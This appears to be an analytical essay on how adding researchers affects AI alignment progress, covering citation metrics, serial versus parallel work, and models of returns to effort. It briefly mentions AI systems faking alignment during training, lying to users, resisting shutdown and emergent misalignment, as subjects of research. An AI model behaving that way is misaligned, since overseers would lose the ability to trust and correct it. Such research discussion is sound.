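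The biggest limitation for hiring decisions is that the number of papers in a field can grow faster than the number of researchers. Matthews (2025), in *Are groundbreaking science discoveries becoming harder to find?*, reports a calculation by the information scientist Vincent Larivière that papers per researcher roughly doubled worldwide between 1996 and 2023. A field whose output of papers quadrupled over that period may therefore have only twice as many researchers. If each researcher had kept publishing at the old rate, the field could have avoided two-thirds of the extra reading without having fewer researchers.

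### The disruption index

Two rows of the table depend on the disruption index, which Russell Funk and Jason Owen-Smith introduced in 2017. Suppose that a paper cites five earlier works. Over the next five years, 10 papers cite it but none of the five, 4 cite it together with at least one of the five, and 6 cite at least one of the five but not the paper itself. Its score is

D = (10 − 4) / (10 + 4 + 6) = 0.3

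A paper would score 1 if every later paper cited it without its sources, and −1 if every later paper cited it alongside them. A high score doesn't require much influence. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) point out in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that a paper with only three later papers in the calculation can score 0.33. Important work can also score low, as did the experiment on Bose-Einstein condensation that helped Wolfgang Ketterle win a Nobel Prize, because researchers nearly always cite it together with its predecessors.

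In 2023, Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Funk reported in *Nature* that the average score across 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents had fallen steeply since the mid-twentieth century. According to The Economist's *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, the finding came up in Congressional hearings and White House speeches.

A paper with no recorded references gets a disruptiveness score of 1 as soon as anyone cites it, because nobody can cite its sources. Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found about 972,000 papers with a score of 1 in the data. A software bug had left them out of the 2023 study's histograms but not its averages. Without them, the decline almost vanished for papers and shrank for patents. Holst and colleagues also checked 100 papers that their own database listed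 as having no references, and 93 did have some. Such errors are more common in older records, so they make early research look more disruptive than it was.

*Nature* published this criticism in August 2026 under a milder title, saying that these errors "can partially drive" the decline. The 2023 team's reply appeared the same day. In an earlier version of that reply, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) applied the critics' regression, which makes a separate allowance for papers without references, to the original data. The average score still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly the gap between an average paper (0.040) and a Nobel-winning one (0.131). They also showed that 23% of the works in the critics' database score 1, compared with 4% in the Web of Science. Many of those works are not research, and INSEAD, the business school where Park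 works, mentions obituaries and children's books.

The reply is convincing about the critics' database, and makes it unlikely that missing references explain the whole decline. The index still looks fragile. If 4% of papers score 1, they alone add 0.04 to the average, which is as much as an average paper's whole score. Any trend in the average therefore depends heavily on whether a small group of odd records is genuine. Holst's university, VUB (2026), does not claim the opposite trend, and says only that the 2023 study is not a reliable basis for concluding that science has become less groundbreaking.

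Longer reference lists cause a separate problem. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020. When every paper cites more, more papers cite any given source, and the last term in the formula grows. In the example above, if the number of later papers citing only the sources had been 46 instead of 6, the score would have fallen from 0.3 to 0.1, even though the paper and the 14 papers citing it were the same. Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli (2025), in *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*, simulated a growing literature in which reference lists lengthened at the real rate, and the index fell much as it had in the 2023 study. When they stopped the lists from growing, the index began to rise.

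They then re-analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015, allowing for reference lists, citations and team size. The remaining change over time was only 0.06 standard deviations, and disruptiveness rose slightly in the last ten years of that period. Their data begin in 1995, so they can't show what happened in the previous half-century. Park and colleagues also found a decline with a version of the index that omits the formula's last term, but Petersen and colleagues consider that version biased too.

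These disputes affect some of the evidence on field size more than the rest. The share of papers that disrupt more than they develop depends only on whether D is above zero, so a larger denominator can't change it. Missing references and longer reference lists still could, since a longer list makes it more likely that a later paper citing the original will also cite one of its sources. The share of highly disruptive papers is much more sensitive to these problems, because scores cluster so closely around zero that a score of 0.0256 was enough to put a paper in the top 5%.

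A comparison between countries gives another reason for caution. Larrègue and Gingras re-plotted data from a 2026 study in *Science* and found that Iraq (57.5%) and Nigeria (56%) had the largest shares of disruptive papers, against 26.9% for China. The ten highest-scoring countries averaged about 1,800 publications, and the ten lowest about 27,000. Few people would conclude that small research systems make more breakthroughs, so drawing that conclusion about small fields from the same disruption index is risky. The results on rankings and shares of citations don't use the index and are more reliable.

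### Small and large teams

A finding about team size is disputed in much the same way, and it matters to funders choosing between many small groups and a few large ones. *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It* (Wu, Wang and Evans, 2017; final version in *Nature*, 2019) studied more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects. Solo papers were as likely as five-author papers to be among the most-cited 5%, but 72% more likely to be among the most disruptive 5%. Ten-person teams were 50% more likely to produce a highly cited paper, but very unlikely to produce a highly disruptive one. Larger teams built on recent and popular work, while smaller teams drew on older and less familiar papers.

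Small teams may score as more disruptive because they attempt different kinds of research. However, nearly two-thirds of the difference remained after comparing papers by the same author in teams of different sizes and controlling for subject matter. But larger teams also write longer papers with longer reference lists, and have more authors who want to cite their own earlier work, all of which lowers the disruption index. When Petersen and colleagues allowed for reference lists, the pattern reversed, and large teams were slightly more disruptive. The difference between teams of 2 and 25 was 0.09 standard deviations, which is too small to guide funding.

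The finding would be hard to apply to alignment even without this objection. Wu and colleagues found consistent exceptions in engineering and computing, where researchers publish mainly at conferences, and their data did not cover conference papers. They also found that small teams with grants from major government agencies were no more disruptive than large ones. If that holds elsewhere, a funder can't get unconventional work just by keeping teams small. Most alignment organisations have only a few people, so the field already has many small teams.

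### Where alignment lies on the scale

The best recent count of papers seems to be in *Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of machine-learning and ethics venues that found 1,282 AI safety papers in 2025, up from 34 in 2020. Safety is a wider category than alignment, so the number for alignment alone is lower. But the count leaves out company reports, forum posts and papers that no conference accepted. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) gives a much narrower count of 693 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI from companies and universities between January 2020 and March 2025, or about 130 a year.

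By either count, alignment is near or below the bottom of the range in which Chu and Evans found an effect. At 1,282 papers a year, their figures imply a correlation of about 0.28 between successive top-50 lists, assuming that it rises by the same amount with each tenfold increase in papers. Doubling the number of papers would raise the correlation by about 0.07, or by about 0.03 after allowing for the age of the field, so this effect is a weak argument against hiring.

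The field might not stay small for long. The number of safety papers roughly doubled every year between 2020 and 2025. That is far faster than headcount grew by any estimate, presumably because many machine-learning researchers outside those headcounts now write occasional safety papers. At that rate, the total would reach about 10,000 in another three years. This seems unlikely, since it would be half of all the papers the same venues accepted in 2025. If the number of papers grew only as fast as technical headcount, at 21 to 26% a year, it would take about a decade to reach 10,000.

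But alignment papers also compete with the rest of machine learning. About 97% of the safety papers in *Whose Safety?* appeared at mainstream venues rather than specialist ethics ones, and its percentages imply about 20,000 accepted papers in 2025 across all the venues it covers. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) found that five leading AI conferences grew from 1,206 papers in 2014 to 12,026 in 2024. NeurIPS, one of the five, had about 5,286 papers in 2025, according to *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026). At 20,000 papers a year, the correlation between top-50 lists would be about 0.57 and the share of disruptive papers about 22%. The effect could therefore be strong for alignment researchers who need the attention of machine-learning reviewers, or of engineers at AI companies who read the same conference papers.

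This is only a weak argument against adding alignment researchers, though. Crowding lowers the value of alignment papers in general, but a hundred more of them would add only 0.5% to those 20,000, so new alignment researchers would cause very little of the crowding.

The burden is also greater for some subfields than for others. Interpretability researchers who study a well-known type of neural network can present their work as an extension of famous papers, which is what overloaded reviewers look for. Agent foundations researchers have few such papers to extend. They can avoid the problem by writing for one another on a forum, where a few hundred readers may be enough to develop the idea, but they will find it harder to persuade a company to use the result.

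### Attention and results

Citations show which work researchers notice, and only indirectly what the field has found out. A result can be correct and useful but rarely cited, and a field can keep solving problems while its most-cited papers stay the same. Duplication, which λ measures in the idea production function, reduces the number of new results, whereas overload makes it less likely that anyone will build on the results that exist.

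The figures on disruption are also compatible with continuing progress in large fields. If 8.8% of papers are highly disruptive in a field with 1,000 papers a year, the field produces 88 of them. At 10,000 papers and 3.6% there are 360, and at 100,000 papers and 0.6% there are 600. The elasticity is about 0.6 for the first tenfold increase and 0.2 for the second. Returns diminish sharply, but the total still rises, even on a measure that probably exaggerates the decline. These elasticities are for papers and come from comparing fields of different sizes, so they don't show what would happen if a funder made one field larger.

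Lost attention matters most where progress depends on researchers changing their minds. If someone finds a reliable way to detect a hidden goal in a model, other researchers can test it on models in which they have planted such goals, so a good method has a fair chance of standing out. An argument that the whole approach to detecting hidden goals is mistaken can't be tested this way and needs readers who will work through it. Outsiders have written highly cited papers in the subfields of star scientists who had died, which suggests that such ideas can go a long time without attention.

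Funders can also pay for reading. Chu and Evans think that cutting the number of papers is impractical, and recommend rewarding fewer, deeper contributions and reserving space in prominent journals for work that doesn't rely on classic papers. An alignment funder could judge grantees on their best two papers instead of all of them, and pay people to replicate new results and write surveys. But the people best able to judge unfamiliar work are often the senior researchers who also supervise newcomers, so some of the time they spend on it would have to come from supervision or their own research.

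## Deciding which alignment work can be done in parallel

Some research would take years even if every newcomer had all the supervision they wanted, because it is serial, meaning each step depends on the one before. Nobody can test a theory until someone has formulated it, and that person may need several years of thinking that can't be divided among several people. Many people can do parallel work at the same time, as when fifty people each test a different AI model for the same fault. Hiring therefore speeds up parallel work much more than serial work.

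### Why Soares thinks alignment researchers do not "stack"

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment organisations, argued in 2023 that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling the number of highly skilled researchers on a team would not cut the time needed to about a quarter.

Soares noticed that able newcomers with ideas of their own usually start a new line of research instead of speeding up an existing one. His examples were Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano, John Wentworth, Adam Shimi and Vanessa Kosoy, who were each pursuing a separate programme. He tried several ways to get people capable of leading research to lead it in the same direction, and each one failed. He thought this was because there are so many possible approaches, and so few people with an intuition worth following, that any two of those people are likely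 to head in different directions.

He thought extra people could still help. A leading researcher sometimes finds one or two others who see the problem the same way, and he thought good support might double a leader's speed. He also thought it healthy for a young field to spread out, but he worried that this might not save time. If every leader's approach would take 30 years to succeed, ten leaders would finish no sooner than one.

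The observation rests on very few people, though, and five researchers make only ten pairs. One commenter, drawing on experience in academia, guessed that two competent researchers interested in the same general topic have between a 1 in 200 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of thinking about a new problem similarly enough, and getting on well enough, to make each other more productive. At those odds, a group of five would almost certainly contain no such pair, while a group of 100 would contain about 5 to 25. The odds are a guess, but whatever they are, the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of headcount. The first few leaders' failure to stack is therefore weak evidence about a field of a thousand, provided that compatible people can find each other.

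### Serial and parallel work

Soares drew the distinction between serial and parallel work in an earlier post, using an invented example. Suppose that aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of these in separate five-year pieces, but the other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years. Ten people would then need 100 years, 20 would need 50, and 40 would need 25, as would 400. The elasticity of speed with respect to headcount is 1 up to 40 people and 0 after that.

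More realistically, Soares added, only a tenth of the people would do the parallel work correctly, and only half of the time. On that assumption, finishing the parallel work within 25 years takes about 720 people instead of 36. The technical field already has somewhere between 600 and 1,200. Taken literally, the example implies that alignment has about enough people for its parallel work, and that the concern should be whether anyone is doing the four long pieces. If the long pieces took 10 years each instead of 25, finishing the parallel work in the same time would take about 1,800 people. Soares made up the numbers to illustrate a point, so they aren't evidence about the right size of the field, but they show that his argument is compatible with a fairly large one.

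Soares considers observing how current AI systems behave the most parallel kind of alignment work, because many people can make observations at once. He considers work that needs a theoretical understanding of minds, or the right concepts for thinking about them, the most serial. He thinks that technical fields often grow up around slightly wrong concepts, and that finding better ones takes a new generation, trained in the old ones but young enough to see past them. If alignment has to go through this three times, a few years of frantic work by thousands of people won't be enough.

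Evidence from subfields that lost star scientists only partly supports this, because their new approaches came mostly from scientists who moved over from other subfields. A field that welcomes such people may be able to replace its concepts without waiting for a new generation.

In that post, Soares mainly criticized alignment research that also makes AI systems more capable. If advanced AI is 26 years away and the longest piece of alignment work takes 25 years, research that brings advanced AI forward by two years guarantees failure, even if it also completes all 900 years of parallel work. In his model, a new researcher can therefore have a negative effect by using up time that nobody can recover.

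### The replies

Several commenters accepted that researchers don't stack but thought this mattered less than Soares believed. They argued that since nobody knows which approach will work, people should try different ones and concentrate only once one looks promising. One said he would probably spread researchers out even if they could stack. Another pointed out that each failed attempt teaches something about the problem, which helps later researchers avoid dead ends. Soares had allowed for something like this when he wrote that the first generation may not be able to see the paths that work.

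Others doubted that the important work is as serial as Soares thinks. One argued that conceptual alignment research has been confused mainly because researchers had no advanced systems to test their ideas on, and that better experiments would speed it up. Another noted that engineering progresses faster in wartime, when governments put far more people on it. A defender of Soares answered that alignment is not yet an engineering problem because nobody knows how to solve it even in principle, and that large numbers of engineers could help once somebody does. This seems right about the order, but it leaves open how much finding a solution in principle depends on experiments that many people can run.

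The historical examples are also ambiguous. Soares mentioned Einstein's general relativity and Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry as work that required someone to retreat for years, but a commenter replied that collaborators had greatly helped both men. Someone else cited successful projects that had concentrated many brilliant people on one problem, and another commenter responded with large efforts that produced little or nothing usable, including Japan's Fifth Generation computer project and Project Orion, the American plan for a nuclear-powered spacecraft.

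Alignment researchers' work may fail to add up partly because of how the field is organised. Academic journals usually reject papers that reinvent an existing concept, which pushes researchers to build on one another's work, while forum readers often reward a new framework with its own vocabulary. Leading researchers are also seldom trained managers, and one commenter thought Soares should have expected his first few attempts at coordination to fail. Better management and stricter reviewing could fix these problems, but neither would reduce the years it takes one person to understand something.

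Kat Woods, of the AI safety organisation Nonlinear, argued in 2022 that alignment needed many more researchers. She thought about 150 people were then working full-time on technical AI safety, up from about five a decade earlier, and that so few people should be expected to make slow progress. In her view, the problem probably needed tens of thousands of people for several decades. She added that research progress is hard to predict even for those doing the research, citing Wilbur Wright, who thought powered flight was 50 years away two years before he helped achieve it. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* also called for a much larger effort, on the grounds that supervising systems more capable than their supervisors is a machine-learning problem that researchers can study scientifically as models improve.

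One of Woods's readers replied that 20 people often achieve more than thousands. Several leading researchers had told him that their working environment had got worse as newcomers with less background joined. He feared that 10,000 alignment researchers would end up chasing a convenient measure of success, as he thought psychologists had done with statistical significance. Woods answered that having more start-ups does not usually reduce innovation. The reader thought that start-ups can at least tell from their revenue whether they are succeeding, whereas newcomers to alignment need mentors and a community, and so tend to copy others. He said the field had grown a lot in five years, but he could name almost no new research agenda from that period. When somebody else pointed to the many new research groups, he agreed that there were many but thought nearly all of them were working on older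 agendas.

Soares thinks newcomers pursue too many directions, while Woods's critic thinks they pursue too few. Both may be right, because Soares was talking about the rare people who can lead research and the critic about everyone else.

### Four toy models

How much either complaint matters depends on how research produces a solution. Suppose that each leading researcher follows a separate path and that the field needs only one path to succeed. Soares uses the simplest version, in which every path takes exactly 30 years.

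In another version, suggested by a commenter, finishing times are random. Each path has the same chance of finishing in any given year, and takes 30 years on average. This is an exponential distribution, and the probability that a path is still unfinished after t years is e^(−t/30). If n paths are independent, the probability that all of them are unfinished is

(e^(−t/30))^n = e^(−nt/30)

which is another exponential distribution, with a mean of 30/n years. Four separate paths are then as good as four people who stack perfectly.

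Neither version is very plausible. If every path takes exactly 30 years, luck plays no role. If finishing times are exponential, someone who has worked on a problem for 20 years is no closer to solving it than someone who started yesterday, and 1,000 independent paths would produce a solution in 11 days on average. A compromise is to assume each path takes 10 years plus a random period averaging 20 years. With n paths, the first success then takes 10 + 20/n years on average.

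| | 1 path | 4 paths | 10 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every path takes 30 years | 30 years (0%) | 30 years (0%) | 30 years (0%) |
| Random, with a mean of 30 years | 30 years (39%) | 7.5 years (86%) | 3 years (99%) |
| 10 years plus a random part with a mean of 20 | 30 years (22%) | 15 years (63%) | 12 years (92%) |

The years are the average time to the first success, and the percentages are the chance of at least one success within 15 years. With a fixed minimum, going from one path to four halves the average wait, but going from four to ten saves only three more years, and no number of paths can bring it below ten. The chance of success by a deadline is more useful than the average wait to a funder who thinks advanced AI is coming soon. Ten paths are much better than four if the deadline is 15 years away, but neither number can produce a success within eight years, because every path takes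 at least ten.

Even when every path takes 30 years, extra people can help if they support the leaders of existing paths instead of starting their own. If good support doubles a leader's speed, as Soares thought possible, the wait falls from 30 years to 15. On this model, a funder should hire assistants for a few leaders and stop looking for new leaders.

Alignment research so far is a weak test of these models. If five independent paths had each been running for ten years, the purely random model would give only a 19% chance that none had succeeded. Nobody has a generally accepted solution to alignment, so either the average path takes much longer than 30 years or there is some minimum time. Both make quick results less likely, but only a minimum time limits how much extra paths can shorten the wait.

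All three models assume that every path eventually works. Commenters thought it more realistic that most lead nowhere, and that nobody can tell which until someone has tried. Suppose that each path has a 2% chance of working, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of n paths works is

1 − 0.98^n

or about 18% for 10 paths, 64% for 50 and 87% for 100. Returns diminish steadily. The 11th path adds 1.6 percentage points, the 51st adds 0.7 and the 101st adds 0.3. Even so, a field that has only ten real paths and can find more people able to start one has a very strong reason to hire them.

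### Paths that share an assumption

The 87% depends heavily on the paths being independent, meaning that the failure of one should not change the estimates for the others. Alignment approaches often rely on the same assumptions about AI systems, so one false assumption could cause many of them to fail.

Suppose that each path on its own still has a 2% chance of working, but that all of them need the same assumption to be true, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being true. Each path must then have a 20% chance of working if the assumption is true, and the chance that at least one of n paths works is 0.1 × (1 − 0.8^n), which can never exceed 10%.

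| Chance that at least one path works | 10 paths | 50 paths | 100 paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent paths | 18% | 64% | 87% |
| Shared assumption, 50% likely to be true | 17% | 44% | 49% |
| Shared assumption, 10% likely to be true | 9% | 10% | 10% |
| All paths succeed or fail together | 2% | 2% | 2% |

Splitting the paths among different assumptions recovers most of the loss. If 100 paths form ten groups of ten, and each group relies on its own assumption with a 10% chance of being true, the chance of at least one success is about 61%, six times the chance when all 100 paths share one assumption. The way new researchers are spread across assumptions can therefore matter more than their number.

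Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, looked at how much alignment techniques have in common, but for a slightly different purpose, to assess whether several techniques used together would all fail at once. If ten techniques each have a 10% chance of failing and the failures are independent, all ten fail together only once in 10 billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, so using ten techniques gives no more protection than using one.

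Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current training methods: learning from human ratings, learning from ratings by another AI system, and training a strong model on a weaker one's answers. Dung and Mai judged that all three could fail under the same five conditions. Two of these are that AI systems learn early in training to pretend to be aligned, and that judging an answer is not much easier than producing it. Debate could fail under all five except early pretence. Six of the seven techniques could fail if systems behave well in training but generalise from it in dangerous ways.

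These are Dung and Mai's own judgements, which they call highly exploratory, and others might have filled in the table differently. Two techniques that share a weakness also won't necessarily fail together. But the overlap is large enough that a hundred projects on cheap training methods should not count as a hundred independent chances of success. Dung and Mai conclude that funders should often prefer a technique with different weaknesses over a more reliable one with the usual weaknesses. The toy model supports the same preference in choosing research.

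One advantage of correlation is that an experiment showing a shared assumption is false lets everyone who relies on it move to other work, provided they are free to change direction. One commenter found that most people he talked to had their own research ideas but believed, correctly in his view, that they had to fit someone else's picture of the field to get paid. If he is right, funders are causing some of the correlation and could reduce it by giving newcomers more freedom.

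### The best of many attempts

In the toy models, an attempt either succeeds or fails. But research results also vary in quality, and a field may benefit mainly from its best one. How much the best result improves with more attempts depends on how quality is distributed.

Suppose that results have a power-law tail, in which the probability that one attempt exceeds x is x^(−a). Among n attempts, about n × x^(−a) will exceed x. The best result lies roughly where this number equals 1, so

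best result ≈ n^(1/a)

The expected best result is this value multiplied by a constant, provided that a is greater than 1. Otherwise the average is infinite. The smaller a is, the heavier the tail. At a = 2, the expected best result grows with the square root of the number of attempts, so four times as many attempts double it. A simulation of this case on R-bloggers (2012), a site for users of the statistics language R, takes 10,000 groups of 100 draws and divides the largest value in each group by the square root of 100.

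The normal distribution has thin tails, but the average best draw from it still rises with the number of draws. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* compares several ways to calculate it. On a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, the best of 100 draws averages about 138 and the best of 1,000 about 149.

| Distribution of results | Best of 1,000 attempts compared with best of 100 | Elasticity |
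|---|---|---|
| Power law, a = 1.1 | 8.1 times as good | 0.91 |
| Power law, a = 1.5 | 4.6 times | 0.67 |
| Power law, a = 2 | 3.2 times | 0.50 |
| Power law, a = 3 | 2.2 times | 0.33 |
| Normal | 1.08 times | 0.03 |

A commenter who had simulated heavy-tailed results reported that the best result grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The formula gives this growth when a is close to 1, but much slower growth when a is 2 or 3.

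Lotka's law gives a rough idea of a. Its exponent describes how many authors have exactly x papers, while a describes how many have more than x, so a equals the exponent minus 1. McAleese's exponent of 2.3 for Alignment Forum posts gives a = 1.3, which means doubling the number of authors would raise the output of the most prolific one by about 70%. Nicholls's exponent of 2.5 for the sciences gives a = 1.5 and a rise of about 59%. The value of ideas could be distributed quite differently from the number of papers or posts per author.

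*How much does performance differ between people* warns that heavy-tailed and thin-tailed distributions may differ only modestly "in the range that matters in practice". A commenter on the piece noted that some heavy-tailed distributions give the top 1% of people a smaller share of the total than a normal distribution does once its negative values are removed. For a funder choosing between 100 and 1,000 researchers, the distribution's shape over the practical range matters more than its shape at extremes nobody will reach.

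The formula also assumes that new attempts come from the same distribution as the old ones, so if the best people joined first, a larger field gains less than the table suggests.

### Evaluations, interpretability, training methods and theory

| Work | What has to happen in sequence | What many people can do at once | Closest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluations | Deciding what to look for; waiting for each new system | Testing different systems and behaviours | Results add up, minus duplication |
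| Interpretability | Inventing a method that gives trustworthy results | Applying it to different models and behaviours | A minimum period, after which results add up |
| Training methods | Testing on ever larger models | Trying different methods | Many long shots with shared assumptions |
| Theory | Developing concepts over several years | Following unrelated ideas | A minimum period, with a low chance of success |

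Evaluations are the most parallel of the four. One person can test whether models lie to users while another tests whether they resist being switched off, as Schlatter and colleagues did in 2025. Neither has to wait for the other, and both results are useful. Every new AI system also creates more to test. Useful results should therefore grow almost in proportion to the number of testers until people start to duplicate one another's tests. Deciding which behaviour would be a real warning sign is the serial part, and adding testers does little to help with it.

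Empirical findings can also build on each other quickly. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to write insecure code and found that the models then behaved badly in unrelated situations, which they called emergent misalignment. Within months, Wang and colleagues (2025) partly explained the effect by tracing it to internal representations resembling "evil" characters that models learn from their original training text. This looks very unlike five leaders on five separate paths, and it happened because the first result was an experiment that others could repeat and investigate.

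Interpretability work seems to be partly serial. Soares's clearest example of parallel alignment work is a large number of researchers studying an artificial mind, but only if good transparency tools already exist. Those tools are still being developed. Dung and Mai say that sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity down into separate concepts, face significant problems of scale and evaluation. If the present tools are sound, the field's 120 or so interpretability researchers can do plenty of work in parallel. But if the tools are misleading, much of that work shares one false assumption, and another hundred people using the same tools would help very little. An independent check of the tools would probably be more useful than another application of them.

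Training methods are also easy to try in parallel for teams with enough computing power, but shared assumptions seem to do the most damage here. The cheap methods overlap so much that a new variant adds little to the chance of overall success. Debate and representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal patterns linked to concepts such as honesty, look like a better pair. Dung and Mai judge that the two share only one clear weakness, dangerous generalisation from training. But whether debate works in practice is still an open question, and Dung and Mai knew of no leading general-purpose system that had used it in training. A few teams that settled this question would probably contribute more than many teams refining methods that companies already use.

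Theory fits Soares's description best. Two examples from 2025 are Scientist AI, a proposal by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues for a system that explains the world and answers questions without pursuing goals, and Elliott Thornley's work on agents designed not to resist shutdown. Extra staff could not have produced either idea much faster. But the two proposals start from different assumptions, so each adds a nearly independent chance of success. If each of the eight people in agent foundations had a separate path with a 2% chance of working, the chance of at least one success would be about 15%, and eight more such people would raise it to about 28%. If those people exist, few other parts of the field could gain as much from so few new researchers.

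The case for theory weakens if little time is left. If theory takes at least ten years and advanced AI is eight years away, no number of theorists would help. One commenter concluded that he should bet on Soares being wrong, because if alignment does require decades of serial thought, his work will hardly affect the outcome. This is reasonable for someone sure that time is short. A funder who is unsure should pay for some theory and some parallel work, and can start the theory first, because adding people later can speed up parallel work but can't make up for a late start on theory.

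## Estimating what additional researchers add: a worked calculation

For work that many people can do at once, a funder can roughly estimate what the next hundred researchers would add, using a curve that relates output to effort. In the idea production function, output grows with headcount raised to the power λ. The main alternative, the rule of logarithmic returns, looks much more pessimistic.

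### The rule of logarithmic returns

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher argued in the 1970s that a science's important results grow with the logarithm of its total effort, so each equal step in results requires multiplying that effort by the same factor. In *The law of logarithmic returns* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt found support for this rule in data on drug approvals, industrial experience curves and past research progress. He had also worked out why the rule might hold.

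His argument starts with a single unsolved problem whose difficulty nobody knows, even to the nearest factor of ten. Cotton-Barratt suggested treating every order of magnitude within a plausible range as equally likely. If the range runs from x to y units of effort, the chance that z units will be enough is

log(z / x) / log(y / x)

Suppose a problem needs somewhere between 100 and 1,000,000 researcher-years, and each tenfold increase in effort within that range adds 25 percentage points to the chance of success. Each doubling then adds about 7.5 points, whether the field goes from 200 researcher-years to 400 or from 200,000 to 400,000. The gain from one more researcher-year is therefore inversely proportional to the effort already spent.

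The formula works badly near the ends of the range. If part of the task is routine work that takes 1,000 researcher-years, no smaller effort can succeed, however lucky the researchers are. The formula also assumes that the problem has a solution, and some problems have none.

Cotton-Barratt then extended the rule to fields with many separate problems. He assumed that their difficulties are spread fairly evenly over several orders of magnitude, and that harder problems are not generally more valuable. Under these assumptions, about as many problems take 10 to 100 researcher-years as take 1 to 10. Solving all the harder problems brings the same total benefit as solving all the easier ones, but takes ten times the work.

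That argument assumes researchers solve the easiest problems first. The curve is much the same if they choose the problems with the best ratio of benefit to effort. If they can't tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once, returns fall a little more slowly. Cotton-Barratt modelled this case in a spreadsheet with 100 problems, each 5% harder than the last. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units of effort, the benefit of an extra unit fell by a factor of 1.4, compared with the factor of 2 that the logarithmic rule predicts. With 200 problems it fell by a factor of 1.9. The results differ from the rule because effort concentrates on the few problems still left. He doubted that this happens in most real fields, where work tends to raise new questions.

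He also assumed that no single discovery is worth far more than the next best, which may be false in alignment. If progress depends on one or two major insights, his single-problem model fits better, but it gives the same pattern of returns.

### How the value of one more person falls

Under the power law, the output added by one more researcher is proportional to headcount raised to the power λ − 1. When a field grows from 100 people to 600, that added output falls to 6^(λ − 1) times its old value, compared with one sixth under logarithmic returns.

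| Researchers | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 | Logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 84% | 71% | 50% |
| 400 | 71% | 50% | 25% |
| 600 | 64% | 41% | 17% |
| 1,200 | 54% | 29% | 8% |

The last column needs care because the two rules measure effort differently. The power law relates a year's output to that year's headcount, while the logarithmic rule relates all results so far to all the effort so far. If a field grows at a steady percentage rate, its accumulated effort grows in proportion to its headcount, so both rise sixfold together and the 17% still holds.

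The distinction matters more when a funder looks ahead. A field of 600 people that has been growing by 21 to 26% a year has accumulated roughly 3,000 researcher-years. If it stayed at 600 people for five years, that total would double to 6,000. With 700 people, it would reach 6,500. Under the logarithmic rule, progress over those five years is proportional to log(6,000 / 3,000) with 600 people and log(6,500 / 3,000) with 700, so the extra 100 people raise it by about 12%.

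That is a good return for a supposedly pessimistic rule, because harder problems slow down the existing 600 people as much as the newcomers. But Cotton-Barratt's model doesn't account for duplicated work, and doing so would lower the 12%.

### Adding 100 people to 600

The power law does allow for duplication. Research labour rises from 600 to 700 if newcomers are as productive as existing researchers, and to 650 if they are half as productive. Total output rises by the following amounts.

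| Newcomers compared with existing researchers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.75 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as productive | 33% | 24% | 15% |
| Equally productive | 17% | 12% | 8% |
| Half as productive | 8% | 6% | 4% |
| A quarter as productive | 4% | 3% | 2% |

At λ = 0.75, a hundred newcomers who are as productive as current researchers add the output of 74 average researchers today. If they are half as productive, they add the output of 37.

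The funder could instead spend the money on the 20 most productive people. If those people produce a share s of the field's output, and extra support raises their output by a proportion r, total output rises by s × r.

| Share of output from the top 20 | Their output rises by 20% | By 50% | By 100% | Rise needed to match 100 equal newcomers at λ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 123% |
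| 25% | 5% | 12.5% | 25% | 49% |
| 50% | 10% | 25% | 50% | 25% |

Twenty people are 3.3% of a field of 600. In Lotka's data, the top 2.7% of physicists made 22% of the contributions, so a share near 25% seems reasonable for the top twenty researchers. Price's law implies a share close to 50%. Publications are rarely that concentrated, although the most important work may be.

In the middle row, funding the top 20 researchers adds more than hiring 100 new ones if it raises the top 20's output by more than about half. The money for 100 salaries would give each of the 20 enough to pay five researchers. If each leader spent it on five assistants, the field would still gain 100 people, but the leaders would have more control over what those people do. The two options differ most when leaders already have all the assistants they can direct and need something else.

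In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science*, Bertolotti, Myers and Tham (2025) asked American professors how much salary they would give up for more research funding or fewer administrative duties. The median professor would give up 10 cents for an extra dollar of funding and $68 to get rid of an hour of administration, so a good administrator may be worth more to a busy leader than a bigger grant.

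Bertolotti and colleagues then inferred each professor's productivity from these choices. Even within narrow fields, someone at the 90th percentile was about 29 times as productive as someone at the 10th. They estimated that reallocating the existing money and time among professors would raise output as much as increasing the budget by about 40%. They call these estimates plausible upper bounds because the results rest on professors' beliefs about themselves and on hypothetical choices. They also found it hard to predict which professors had too much or too little support, so a funder who tried to reallocate money would often give it to the wrong people.

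### Which assumption matters most

The hiring estimate depends most on how productive the newcomers are. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 roughly doubles the gain from 100 equally productive people, from 8% to 17%. At λ = 0.75, the gain is about eight times as large when recruits are twice as productive as existing staff as when they are a quarter as productive. That range of productivity looks quite narrow next to the 29-fold gap between strong and weak researchers. At the same λ, 100 equally productive recruits add 6% instead of 12% if the field already has 1,200 researchers.

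For the top 20, the least certain number is the increase in their output. Nobody seems to have measured how much more a leading alignment researcher gets done with twice the budget, and guessing 100% instead of 20% makes the answer five times as large.

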